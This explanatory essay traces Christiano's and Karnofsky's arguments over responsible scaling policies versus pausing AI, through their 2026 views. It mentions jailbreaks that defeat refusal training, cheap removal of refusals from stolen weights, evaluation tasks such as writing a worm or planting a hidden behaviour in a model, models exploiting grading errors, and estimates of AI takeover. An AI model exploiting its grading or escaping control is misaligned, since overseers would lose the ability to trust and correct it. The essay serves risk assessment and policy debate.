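# Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky on responsible scaling and pausing AI development

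## The two posts of October 2023 and the policies they defended

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI developer publicly states which model capabilities require which protective measures, and what it will do if those measures are not ready. In late October 2023, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who had both helped to shape and promote the idea, each published a post on how RSPs related to a more drastic proposal, halting the development of more capable AI. Both wrote that an enforced worldwide halt would be the safest course if the world agreed about the danger. No such agreement existed, and both explained why they were putting their effort into RSPs in the meantime.

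### The authors and their interests

Christiano worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his official biography at the US standards agency he later joined, he had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. One ARC project, ARC Evals, tested frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities. It later became a separate organisation, METR, whose profile *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former board member and technical adviser.

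The RSP idea was largely Christiano's. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which introduced the idea in September 2023, credits him with "much of the intellectual content and design". Anthropic, the AI company that published the first such policy, wrote that it had followed the framework he and ARC Evals were developing.

Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In February 2023 he announced, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, that he would step away from running the organisation to explore AI safety standards, which companies would at first enforce on themselves and governments might enforce later. In July he permanently stepped down as co-chief executive and became Director of AI Strategy, which he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). He later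 recalled, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), that he had worked with METR to define RSPs and make the public case for them.

Karnofsky (2023) began *We're Not Ready*, the second of the two October posts, by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In March he had written that his wife had pledged 80 percent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI equity. Readers pressed him on this all year. One warned in February that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a conflict of interest tends to work more through bias and self-deception than through conscious reasoning. Another, commenting on the October post, asked how far the conflict explained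 why he favoured RSPs over a pause.

Karnofsky gave his fullest answer the following spring, in the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). He wrote that he could not claim impartiality, with or without the equity, and that he expected almost everything he advocated to lower its value, if it had any effect. That is easy to believe of a promise to stop training, but less obvious of a framework that also gives a company a respectable way to continue, which was the effect that readers who distrusted RSPs had in mind. His stated preference for a pause, at least, ran against his household's financial interest.

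### Why a more capable model might need more protection

Developers train a language model with software that repeatedly has it predict pieces of text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the next prediction. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the amount of calculation involved is called computing power, or compute. By 2023 developers had learned that training with more compute and more data fairly dependably produces more capable models, and they called this scaling. In the debate over RSPs, METR used the word in a wider sense for any broad increase in capability, including gains from better prompting, added tools, or fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further using relatively little compute.

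Weapons were the usual example of why capability matters for safety. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no specialist knowledge. He supposes that a model's advice would give this person a better than one in ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A model that gives poor answers about biology creates no such danger, so its developer needs only ordinary precautions. The developer of the stronger model must prevent users from getting the advice out of it, but users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that defeat a model's training to refuse. The developer must also prevent theft of the weights, because a thief can remove the refusal training altogether. Anthropic judged that removing it would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of what the model's original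 training had cost.

A developer also cannot undo the theft of a model. As Karnofsky pointed out, people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, so a stolen model that looks harmless today might become dangerous later. The advocates of RSPs therefore wanted limits on training as well as on release, since some of the risk arises as soon as the weights exist.

### What METR meant by an RSP

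METR, still under the name ARC Evals, published its account on 26 September 2023. An RSP, in its definition, specifies the level of AI capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those measures improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things:

- limits, meaning the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, or possibly unsafe
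- protections, the parts of the developer's current measures that it needs in order to contain catastrophic risk
- evaluation, a procedure for catching early warning signs promptly
- response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot quickly catch up
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word, criticise the policy, and see any change to it coming

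The fourth item is a conditional pause, which begins only if a stated condition is met. Its length depends on how hard the missing protection is to build. For the weapons example, METR asked for reliable refusals and for security good enough to keep the weights from malicious actors. A developer whose model didn't refuse reliably would have to withhold it even from its own staff, and one without adequate security would have to stop developing further models of that kind until its security improved. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection might require advances in basic science that nobody could schedule, so an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. METR also suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful competitors continue.

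### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the measures required to possess a model with a given degree of capability, and those required to let anybody use it.

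| Level | Capability | Needed to train or store the model | Needed to use or release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, refusal training, a channel for reporting faults |
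| ASL-3 | A substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Expert testers try and fail to extract catastrophic help; monitoring of all use |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined | To be settled before training any ASL-3 model | To be settled before training any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought there was a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3.

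To find out when a model was approaching the next level, the company promised to test it every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It set the tests to trigger early, with a safety buffer of about six times in effective compute between the trigger and the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

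The arithmetic holds only if the tests set the trigger at the right level, and in 2023 nobody could be sure they did. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques.

Anthropic's provisional test for autonomy consisted of five tasks, each of which should take a human expert between two and eight hours. One task was to build a simple worm that would spread across a closed network of poorly secured machines, and another was to add a hidden behaviour to an openly available language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign of ASL-3.

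The next step depended on whether the protective measures for the higher level were ready. If they were, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause training and study how dangerous the model really was. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a better test, amend the policy and resume. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put the required security measures in place. If a model had already passed the level unnoticed, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

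Anthropic itself wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up. Still, Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the policy would require it to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety work fell behind.

### The demand for a plain answer

The public was already discussing a different kind of pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)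 that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. Unlike an RSP, the letter did not make the pause conditional on tests of a particular model, since its signatories thought the time to stop had already come.

By autumn governments were taking an interest too. Britain was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit in November, and its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had spoken in favour of what the government called "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, described the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. RSPs could now become the model for official policy, and people who wanted an immediate halt had reason to ask whether RSP advocates privately wanted one as well. Several people told Karnofsky that it would help if he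 stated his position publicly.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, who signed with a first name only, were less polite. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real opinion. They said they had often met people who believed that progress towards human-level AI should stop, judged this infeasible, and then campaigned for something milder while keeping quiet about their belief so as to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, whatever the motive, and gave RSPs as their newest example. They complained that people had often told them that they were a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping now, and that Anthropic's chief executive had used his company's policy to paint a moratorium as an extreme position. Of the people who had not spoken up, they wrote, "The loudest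 silence is from Paul Christiano".

Commenters raised two objections to the charge. One said that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, so long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the labs' safety teams actually held the belief, since genuine disagreement could look like concealment to somebody convinced of the opposite. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, dismissed the defence that an omission is not a lie. The dispute over the word "lie" matters less than Leahy and Gabe's request that anyone who thought a saner world would stop should write so in public.

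Christiano did so the same day. Within hours, a commenter on the accusation pointed out that he had just published a post setting out his view of a pause and his reasons for not making it his main demand, so the line about his silence was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The complaint behind it had more substance, because RSPs had been public for a month and METR's account of them had left room for misunderstanding. On 26 October METR revised its text after readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be achieved globally and reliably. METR added a link to Christiano's views and wrote that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future". Karnofsky published his post a day later.

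Both men offered RSPs as an alternative to staking everything on an immediate pause. Neither offered them as an alternative to regulation.

Christiano thought good RSPs could dramatically reduce the risk and would make effective regulation more likely. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but that such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he did not want it to be the only option under consideration. He did not think voluntary commitments were enough, because they were unlikely to be universal or adequately overseen, and he thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

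Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that the world was not ready for it. If the decision were his, he would have the world pause now. Since it was not, he backed RSPs as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept, because they had to agree only that certain conditions would justify a pause. He also thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

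## The pause each author preferred and the partial pauses they doubted

### A halt to training, chips and algorithms

When Karnofsky wrote that he would have the world pause, he meant much more than a ban on training large models. In his hypothetical world, everybody has come to share his view of the risk, and governments then stop all investment in and work on:

- general improvements in AI capability beyond the best models of the day, including those that come from training larger language models
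- building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips, along with the parts of the supply chain most useful for making it
- new algorithms that could contribute significantly to general capability

A narrower pause would let some progress continue, because developers can make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, and for a lack of better algorithms with more chips. People could still improve AI at particular jobs, such as search or resisting jailbreaks. Karnofsky admitted that the line between such work and general improvement was blurry and that policy could not draw it perfectly. His hypothetical assumed that researchers shared his fears and would try hard to avoid major breakthroughs, which real researchers might not do.

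Karnofsky's global pause would end once it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe. The world would advance that far and pause again before the risk became more than negligible, which might be soon. He thought it plausible that the right course was decades or more of pauses and small steps. This pause would set a heavier burden of proof than an RSP, because it would stop everyone until there was good scientific reason to think the next step safe, while Anthropic's first policy let the company continue until a test gave a warning.

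Christiano's ideal was a lasting, enforced global pause that would also stop companies from designing or making certain kinds of computing hardware. He did not single out algorithms, and his only condition for restarting was that the world be better prepared. He was also more comfortable than Karnofsky with not pausing. He thought the risk in 2023 was still low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing danger.

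Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and roughly as they were going. His argument depends only on the lower end of that range, which is too wide to be much of a forecast. He also saw a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a few years. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a chance of more than 1 in 100 from that early scenario alone. He did not think adequate protective measures could be ready in time, because information security might take years to build up and alignment needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. Even decades might not be enough.

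He had not wanted a pause a few years earlier, but by 2023 he thought the best models were advanced enough that researchers could learn a huge amount by studying them during a pause. He also found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model, or a better way of using an existing one, would pose catastrophic risks.

### How a partial pause could backfire

Karnofsky worried that a campaign for a global pause might produce a partial pause, one that leaves out some countries, developers or sources of progress. If only some countries stopped, many researchers might move to the others. If governments temporarily banned large training runs without restricting hardware, algorithms or post-training improvements, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban failed, and the international race could be more intense. He thought the ban could fail if developers found a way to scale that it did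 not technically cover, if governments lifted it in response to an attractive but inadequate safety measure, or if people decided that its advocates had raised a false alarm.

He also worried that, under badly designed rules that relied on developers' honour, the people most concerned about the risk might stop building AI while the least concerned raced ahead. The same could happen if the campaign won no regulation at all, or won rules against releasing language models but not against training them.

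Karnofsky then considered two hypothetical pauses. In the first, the US Congress passes a moratorium on training runs that use more compute than the best existing models. It has broad public support and is implicitly meant to last until science can put a convincing limit on the risk. He thought, with very low confidence, that this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, none abroad, and no limits on hardware or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries how seriously America took the threat. In the second, a president pauses scaling through executive orders that the next party in power will probably overturn, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. He guessed that this would be bad.

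The two measures differ in how long each would last and how much public support stood behind it. Neither covers chips or algorithms, so coverage can't explain why he judged them differently. Companies and foreign governments have a reason to adjust to a law they expect to survive, but if an order will lapse in a few years, they have a reason to wait and perhaps to stockpile.

Christiano made a similar distinction. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new hardware, would have ambiguous effects on the risk of global catastrophe. The main dangers were that AI development would catch up faster later, with more hardware available, and that it would move to jurisdictions with laxer rules. But he wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting domestic policies that would often lead to temporary pauses or slowdowns. They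 might require further protective measures before anyone trained a model larger than the existing ones, and some of those measures, such as major security improvements, could take a fairly long time. Or they might limit how fast the effective compute used for frontier training could grow, which would make the transition more gradual for society.

### What happens when a freeze ends

Both men had in mind a hardware overhang, in which unused computing power builds up during a halt on training and allows a sudden jump when the halt ends. As an invented example, suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and that better algorithms also double what developers get from each chip every year. Effective compute then grows fourfold a year. The table sets the largest run at the start to 1 and compares two-year halts of different breadth.

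| What stops for two years | Largest run after one year | Largest run after two years | First run after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 16 | No halt |
| Training only | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Training and algorithmic progress | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Training, algorithmic progress and chip production | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a pause stops only training, the first model trained afterwards may use sixteen times as much effective compute as any model people have studied. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a safety buffer of about six times. A developer could still interrupt the training run to test the model, but tests that would otherwise have been a year apart might be only weeks apart.

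The argument has a limit, because with the same numbers, the model that follows the halt is no more powerful than the one developers would have trained by then anyway. The world gains two years but loses the chance to learn from the models in between, and whether that leaves it worse off depends on how well people use the time. Karnofsky feared that progress would be faster than it would have been without a halt, but for that to happen, the halt must also make developers race harder when it ends.

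It is also uncertain whether the supply of chips would keep doubling during a pause. One reader of Christiano's post argued that training larger models is what draws investment into chips, and that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical analogue for a hardware overhang. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause but similarly argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which a pause would probably end. If so, the overhang would be much smaller. The lack of precedents is weaker evidence. Governments have seldom banned the main use of a product while its makers went on improving it, so there may be few past cases in which an overhang could have appeared. In March 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) still listed overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm.

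Stopping chip production as well would remove the problem, if the public accepted it. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Geoffrey Miller cited surveys suggesting that a strongly enforced global pause would get quite a bit of support. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people might accept a pause on scaling but not one on hardware. He thought a halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, with huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market. He said he might be overestimating how much hardware production would have to stop. Another commenter, Nick K., thought the damage would depend on the details. If governments also required chips that monitor their own use, the existing companies might keep their lead by developing them, much as car makers have had to switch to electric vehicles.

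Public opinion has since moved toward Miller's view, at least on the general question. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But the poll doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection, because the 64 percent may be thinking of electricity use or jobs, and a person can want slower AI without wanting to close chip factories.

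### Would alignment research stop too?

In arguing for a pause, Karnofsky assumed that researchers could use the extra time to make good progress on the models they already had. He acknowledged that others thought further scaling was important for safety work, because a lot of alignment research would go better with more advanced systems. People still compare doing safety research during a pause to trying to make jet airliners safe with only propeller planes to work on, and the usual answer is that nobody has yet made the propeller planes safe.

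By 2026 the case for stronger models rested more on their use as research assistants than on their value as objects of study. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are scarce and slow. He does not take this as an argument against restraint, because he argues that the time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up, though he opposes a pause.

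Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, trusts automated help much less. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. There is also some evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily better at safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. This is one result on one model, and it does not show that an older model would have done better.

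A pause could increase the amount of alignment work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capability research and moves its staff to alignment and products. The company would keep its existing models, so its automated researchers would remain available at their current level.

The objection that safety work needs stronger models was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Researchers then could reasonably complain that their models were too weak to show the behaviour they feared, or to help much with the research. The models of 2026 can do a good deal of research, and Christiano thinks recent incidents show that misaligned behaviour is more than a theoretical possibility. The objection still has some force for the most powerful systems. According to the summary of his November interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months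 away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, Christiano expects better grading of models' work, and fixes for models that exploit grading errors, to help for the next few generations. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the rapid acceleration.

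### Christiano's proposal of autumn 2026

Christiano had by then become much more worried about the near term. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices in particular. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He presented these figures as statements of his beliefs, not as the output of a model.

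Christiano's main reason was the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all of that research, better algorithms produce better automated researchers, which find still better algorithms. He thought that full automation could easily take from several months to several years. He wrote that within six months of full automation, the field might make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was invented. In 2023 he had discussed pauses mainly in terms of training runs and hardware, but in this newer account the most dangerous growth could come from algorithms, with little need for new chips.

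Over three evenings in Toronto, 9–11 November, he made the argument to a general audience in the Hinton Lectures, hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). On the first night he said that if development continued as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A few days later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview with Patel, he called the risk over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

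The rise since September may be less steep than these figures suggest. Constantin (2026) put the new one in the headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, but by ratio, 4 percent is closer to 10 than to 1. The coin flip also assumes that AI development continues at full speed, while the 15 percent allowed for the chance that somebody would slow down. He did tell his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming.

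He proposed that the labs pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Constantin quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a stricter condition for resuming, which is that both alignment and security must be ready. In Toronto, Christiano had described slowing down as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

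An RSP's conditional pause depends on the developer being able to stop when the warning comes. Christiano now doubted this, because a rival could steal a half-finished superintelligence or the methods for building one. The developer would then have to choose between continuing with something it thought dangerous and letting the rival go on alone. He wanted to slow down immediately, while that meant giving up less, to build the means of slowing down later.

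The proposal deals well with theft and algorithmic progress, two of the worries of 2023. It covers the algorithmic progress that Karnofsky's weaker pauses left out, and in the invented example above it cuts the jump after two years from sixteenfold to fourfold. It also has a clearer end point than Karnofsky's negligible risk, because outside experts can test a company's security by attacking it. But Karnofsky had thought that adequate security could take years, and chips would keep accumulating in the meantime.

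Good security would stop a foreign competitor from taking American methods, but not from developing its own. Christiano wrote in September that an acceptable level of risk would need domestic and international coordination, and Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far too short to cover the years that alignment requires. An agreement on algorithms would also be unusually hard to check. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor and prevent than the use of large amounts of compute, and that every secret advance makes any compute that has escaped control more powerful. A pause on algorithms could easily end up depending on the honour system that Karnofsky feared.

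## The argument for scaling under conditions

Neither Christiano nor Karnofsky set out his case for RSPs as a formal argument, but between them their 2023 posts rely on five premises:

1. The risk in 2023 was low enough for a developer to continue if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to danger. Christiano held this. Karnofsky did not rely on it, and would have had the world stop.
2. Signs of danger will probably appear before a catastrophe. This was Christiano's view. Karnofsky wanted much better science before he would count on it.
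3. Developers will then either have adequate protective measures or stop. Christiano thought this likely under very good RSPs. Karnofsky later wrote, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his core goals.
4. People who disagree about the size of the risk can agree on conditions for stopping. This was mainly Karnofsky's argument, though Christiano also thought that RSPs made sense on a wider range of beliefs than a pause did.
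5. Company policies make good regulation more likely. Both men held this.

Both arguments depend heavily on the claim about regulation. Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, and Karnofsky wanted a broad coalition largely because he expected it to produce better laws.

### Christiano's tenfold estimate

Christiano thought that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. When a commenter pressed him, he explained that he was imagining international coordination, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. He did not mean Anthropic's 2023 policy. He thought such coordination would still need significantly less political will than a global pause.

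Christiano's estimate depends on how often a warning would come in time. In his view, a good standard has to identify more than 90 percent of unsafe systems as unsafe, but it doesn't have to establish that a system is safe. If everyone acts on the warnings, roughly a tenth of the risk remains. He thought Anthropic's provisional ASL-3 threshold was well over 90 percent likely to be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe, and he worried more that developers would not adopt good policies or carry them out.

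Even a tenfold reduction could leave a lot of risk. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent risk of extinction "responsible", and he doubted that the policies had the right name. He thought a more pessimistic person might still expect a 10 percent or greater chance of global catastrophe even if every developer adopted a very good RSP. He also expected that an RSP would not address some dangers at all. Elsewhere, he had estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would go wrong in some other way during a period of very fast technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia.

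The result also depends on how many developers take part. Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers each pose a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and simply add the risks together. Without any policies, the total is about 10 percent. If all five adopt a policy that cuts their risk tenfold, it falls to 1 percent. If only three do, it falls to about 4.6 percent, with 4 points coming from the other two. Stricter rules for the three could remove at most another 0.6 points, so almost all further reduction has to come from the two without policies. This assumes that those two carry on as before. If they respond to their rivals' caution by racing, and their risk rises to 4.7 percent each, the total returns to about 10 percent.

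The commenter who had pressed Christiano thought the tenfold figure was far too high, even with good coordination. He argued that the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and that a few more years of work are unlikely to make the difference. Christiano replied that a very good RSP would lead to a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard. After a $10 trillion industry had been paused for years, he expected society to put far more effort into the problem, perhaps a thousand times as much as in a low-effort case. If that failed too, he thought there was perhaps an even chance that society would hold off for many years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation.

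The commenter raised his estimate only from a 1.15-fold reduction in risk to about 1.25-fold, which removes 20 percent of the risk. A tenfold reduction removes 90 percent. Christiano had some sympathy for the view that more than a tenth of the risk comes from cases where developers would need a qualitatively different approach to AI. If an RSP does nothing in those cases, it can't cut the total risk tenfold. Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction therefore requires the rules to prohibit the dangerous approach until somebody finds another, which comes close to the lasting pause he thought politically unlikely.

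Not everyone agreed that scaling should continue, even in 2023. One commenter, who had helped design how Anthropic's tests would draw out a model's abilities, agreed that an individual company or country could defensibly continue, but did not think it sensible for the world as a whole. The commenter saw perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that better tools and fine-tuning would overcome key limitations of the existing models, and would not have scaled them up if the decision had been theirs. Christiano also wanted more caution than Anthropic's policy required. He would have voted for a lower threshold than ASL-3, or for stricter protective measures on any system larger than LLaMA, a language model Meta released that year. But he said that he was not the median decision-maker, and that after making his case he would look for a workable compromise.

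### A compromise with whom?

Karnofsky had a wide compromise in mind. He thought that people's views on AI risk varied too much for a big coalition to form around his preferred pause, but that RSPs might win over three groups who did not share his fears:

- people who thought the risks far off, far-fetched or ridiculous
- people who thought the risks might be real and near, but expected progress in security and alignment to deal with them, helped by further scaling
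- people who thought the risks real and near but perhaps small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead in AI

Neither a sceptic nor an optimist gives up much by promising to stop if a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon. The sceptic doesn't expect this to happen, and the optimist expects the protective measures to be ready. The argument is weaker for people who care most about keeping America's lead in AI, because they have little reason to accept a condition that binds only American companies. METR's escape clause partly addressed that worry but made the promise looser. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was simply agreeing that the world had to prepare for a pause. People could revise the conditions afterwards, and accepting some would not rule out others.

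None of the three groups wanted stricter limits than Karnofsky proposed, and critics objected because he had called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. One commenter said it was meaningless to call something a compromise while ignoring everyone who disagreed from one side. He wrote that he could as easily call global limits on computing power a compromise with everyone, then admit in a footnote that he meant only people more pessimistic than himself. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because he thought a compromise with them was the most likely to produce progress. Another commenter objected to any compromise with companies whose work might kill her or him. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counted in a policy's favour but was not decisive.

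This was reasonable as a tactic, because companies could refuse to adopt an RSP, while people who wanted a moratorium had no comparable veto. But it meant the least worried parties would largely set the terms.

A more substantial objection concerned the burden of proof. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compares AI with nuclear power. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they understand how it works and how it can fail. Nobody could show this for the then-unreleased GPT-5. In ordinary risk management, the essay argues, "we don't know" counts as a failure. A reader of Karnofsky's post similarly complained that RSPs let developers continue until somebody proved a model dangerous, and thought governments might be willing to start with something stricter.

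A defender replied that a good RSP puts the burden on the developer, who has to make a sound safety argument before each risky step. Anthropic's first policy already included a simple argument that its model was probably safe because the company had tested it and it lacked the abilities that define ASL-3. The defender put the overall risk below 1 percent while this argument held, but expected the argument to fail eventually.

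If a weak model can't do a dangerous task even with help from skilled testers, that is real evidence of safety, though the tests may miss some dangers. When a stronger model can do the task, its developer must show that its protective measures work. Christiano expected this to require new science by ASL-4. He also wanted effective independent oversight, because Anthropic's board could still approve changes to the company's responsible scaling policy.

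### Hubinger's defence

The best statement of the case for conditions is Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would justify ending it, and should therefore campaign to put that requirement into RSPs. Companies and governments would then have a definite proposal to adopt, and would find it easier to accept because they would be giving up possible future gains rather than present ones.

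His plan relied on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, and he thought developers could make these tests reliable through fine-tuning and careful engineering. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, which nobody yet knew how to test reliably. Early RSPs would therefore depend mostly on capability tests, and would openly admit that they did not specify what evidence could prove a model safe once it might be capable of taking over. Governments would see that most companies had made commitments and would make them compulsory for the rest. Developers whose models might be capable of taking over would have to understand them well enough to specify that evidence. Until they did, they could not continue scaling, and would have to move people to research on how models work inside.

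A conditional pause can be as strict as an unconditional one, since the requirement for resuming may be impossible to meet. But it needs a government to enforce it. A commenter looking back in early 2025 thought the title of Hubinger's post was wrong about voluntary RSPs and roughly right about RSPs enforced through regulation, ideally international. The commenter noted that about a year and a half after its first policy, even Anthropic had not added requirements for ASL-4. Hubinger pointed out that government action had been the second step of his plan. In the 2026 discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that RSPs were now extremely unlikely to become regulation, and that people should therefore put less weight on the plan.

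Karnofsky's coalition has done somewhat better. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow down, which is close to the step Karnofsky considered most valuable, without having to agree on when to do it. The letter is weak evidence about the people he most needed to persuade, because employees who sign such a letter are more worried than most sceptics of AI risk.

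### Floor or ceiling?

Christiano expected RSPs to help governments by informing them about existing practice, building experience with the necessary procedures, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. Karnofsky thought RSPs would help whether or not there was strong political support for regulation. If there was, he expected governments to treat the companies' policies as a minimum and go further. He thought that even without that support, including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major gain.

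Critics feared that the policies would become a ceiling instead, because governments might write them into law, believe they had dealt with the danger, and do nothing more. One commenter on Christiano's post called this regulatory capture. Another argued that an RSP was no improvement if people mistook it for sufficient progress. Hubinger, however, expected small successes to make larger ones easier, and cited research suggesting that American presidents gain influence when they get legislation through Congress.

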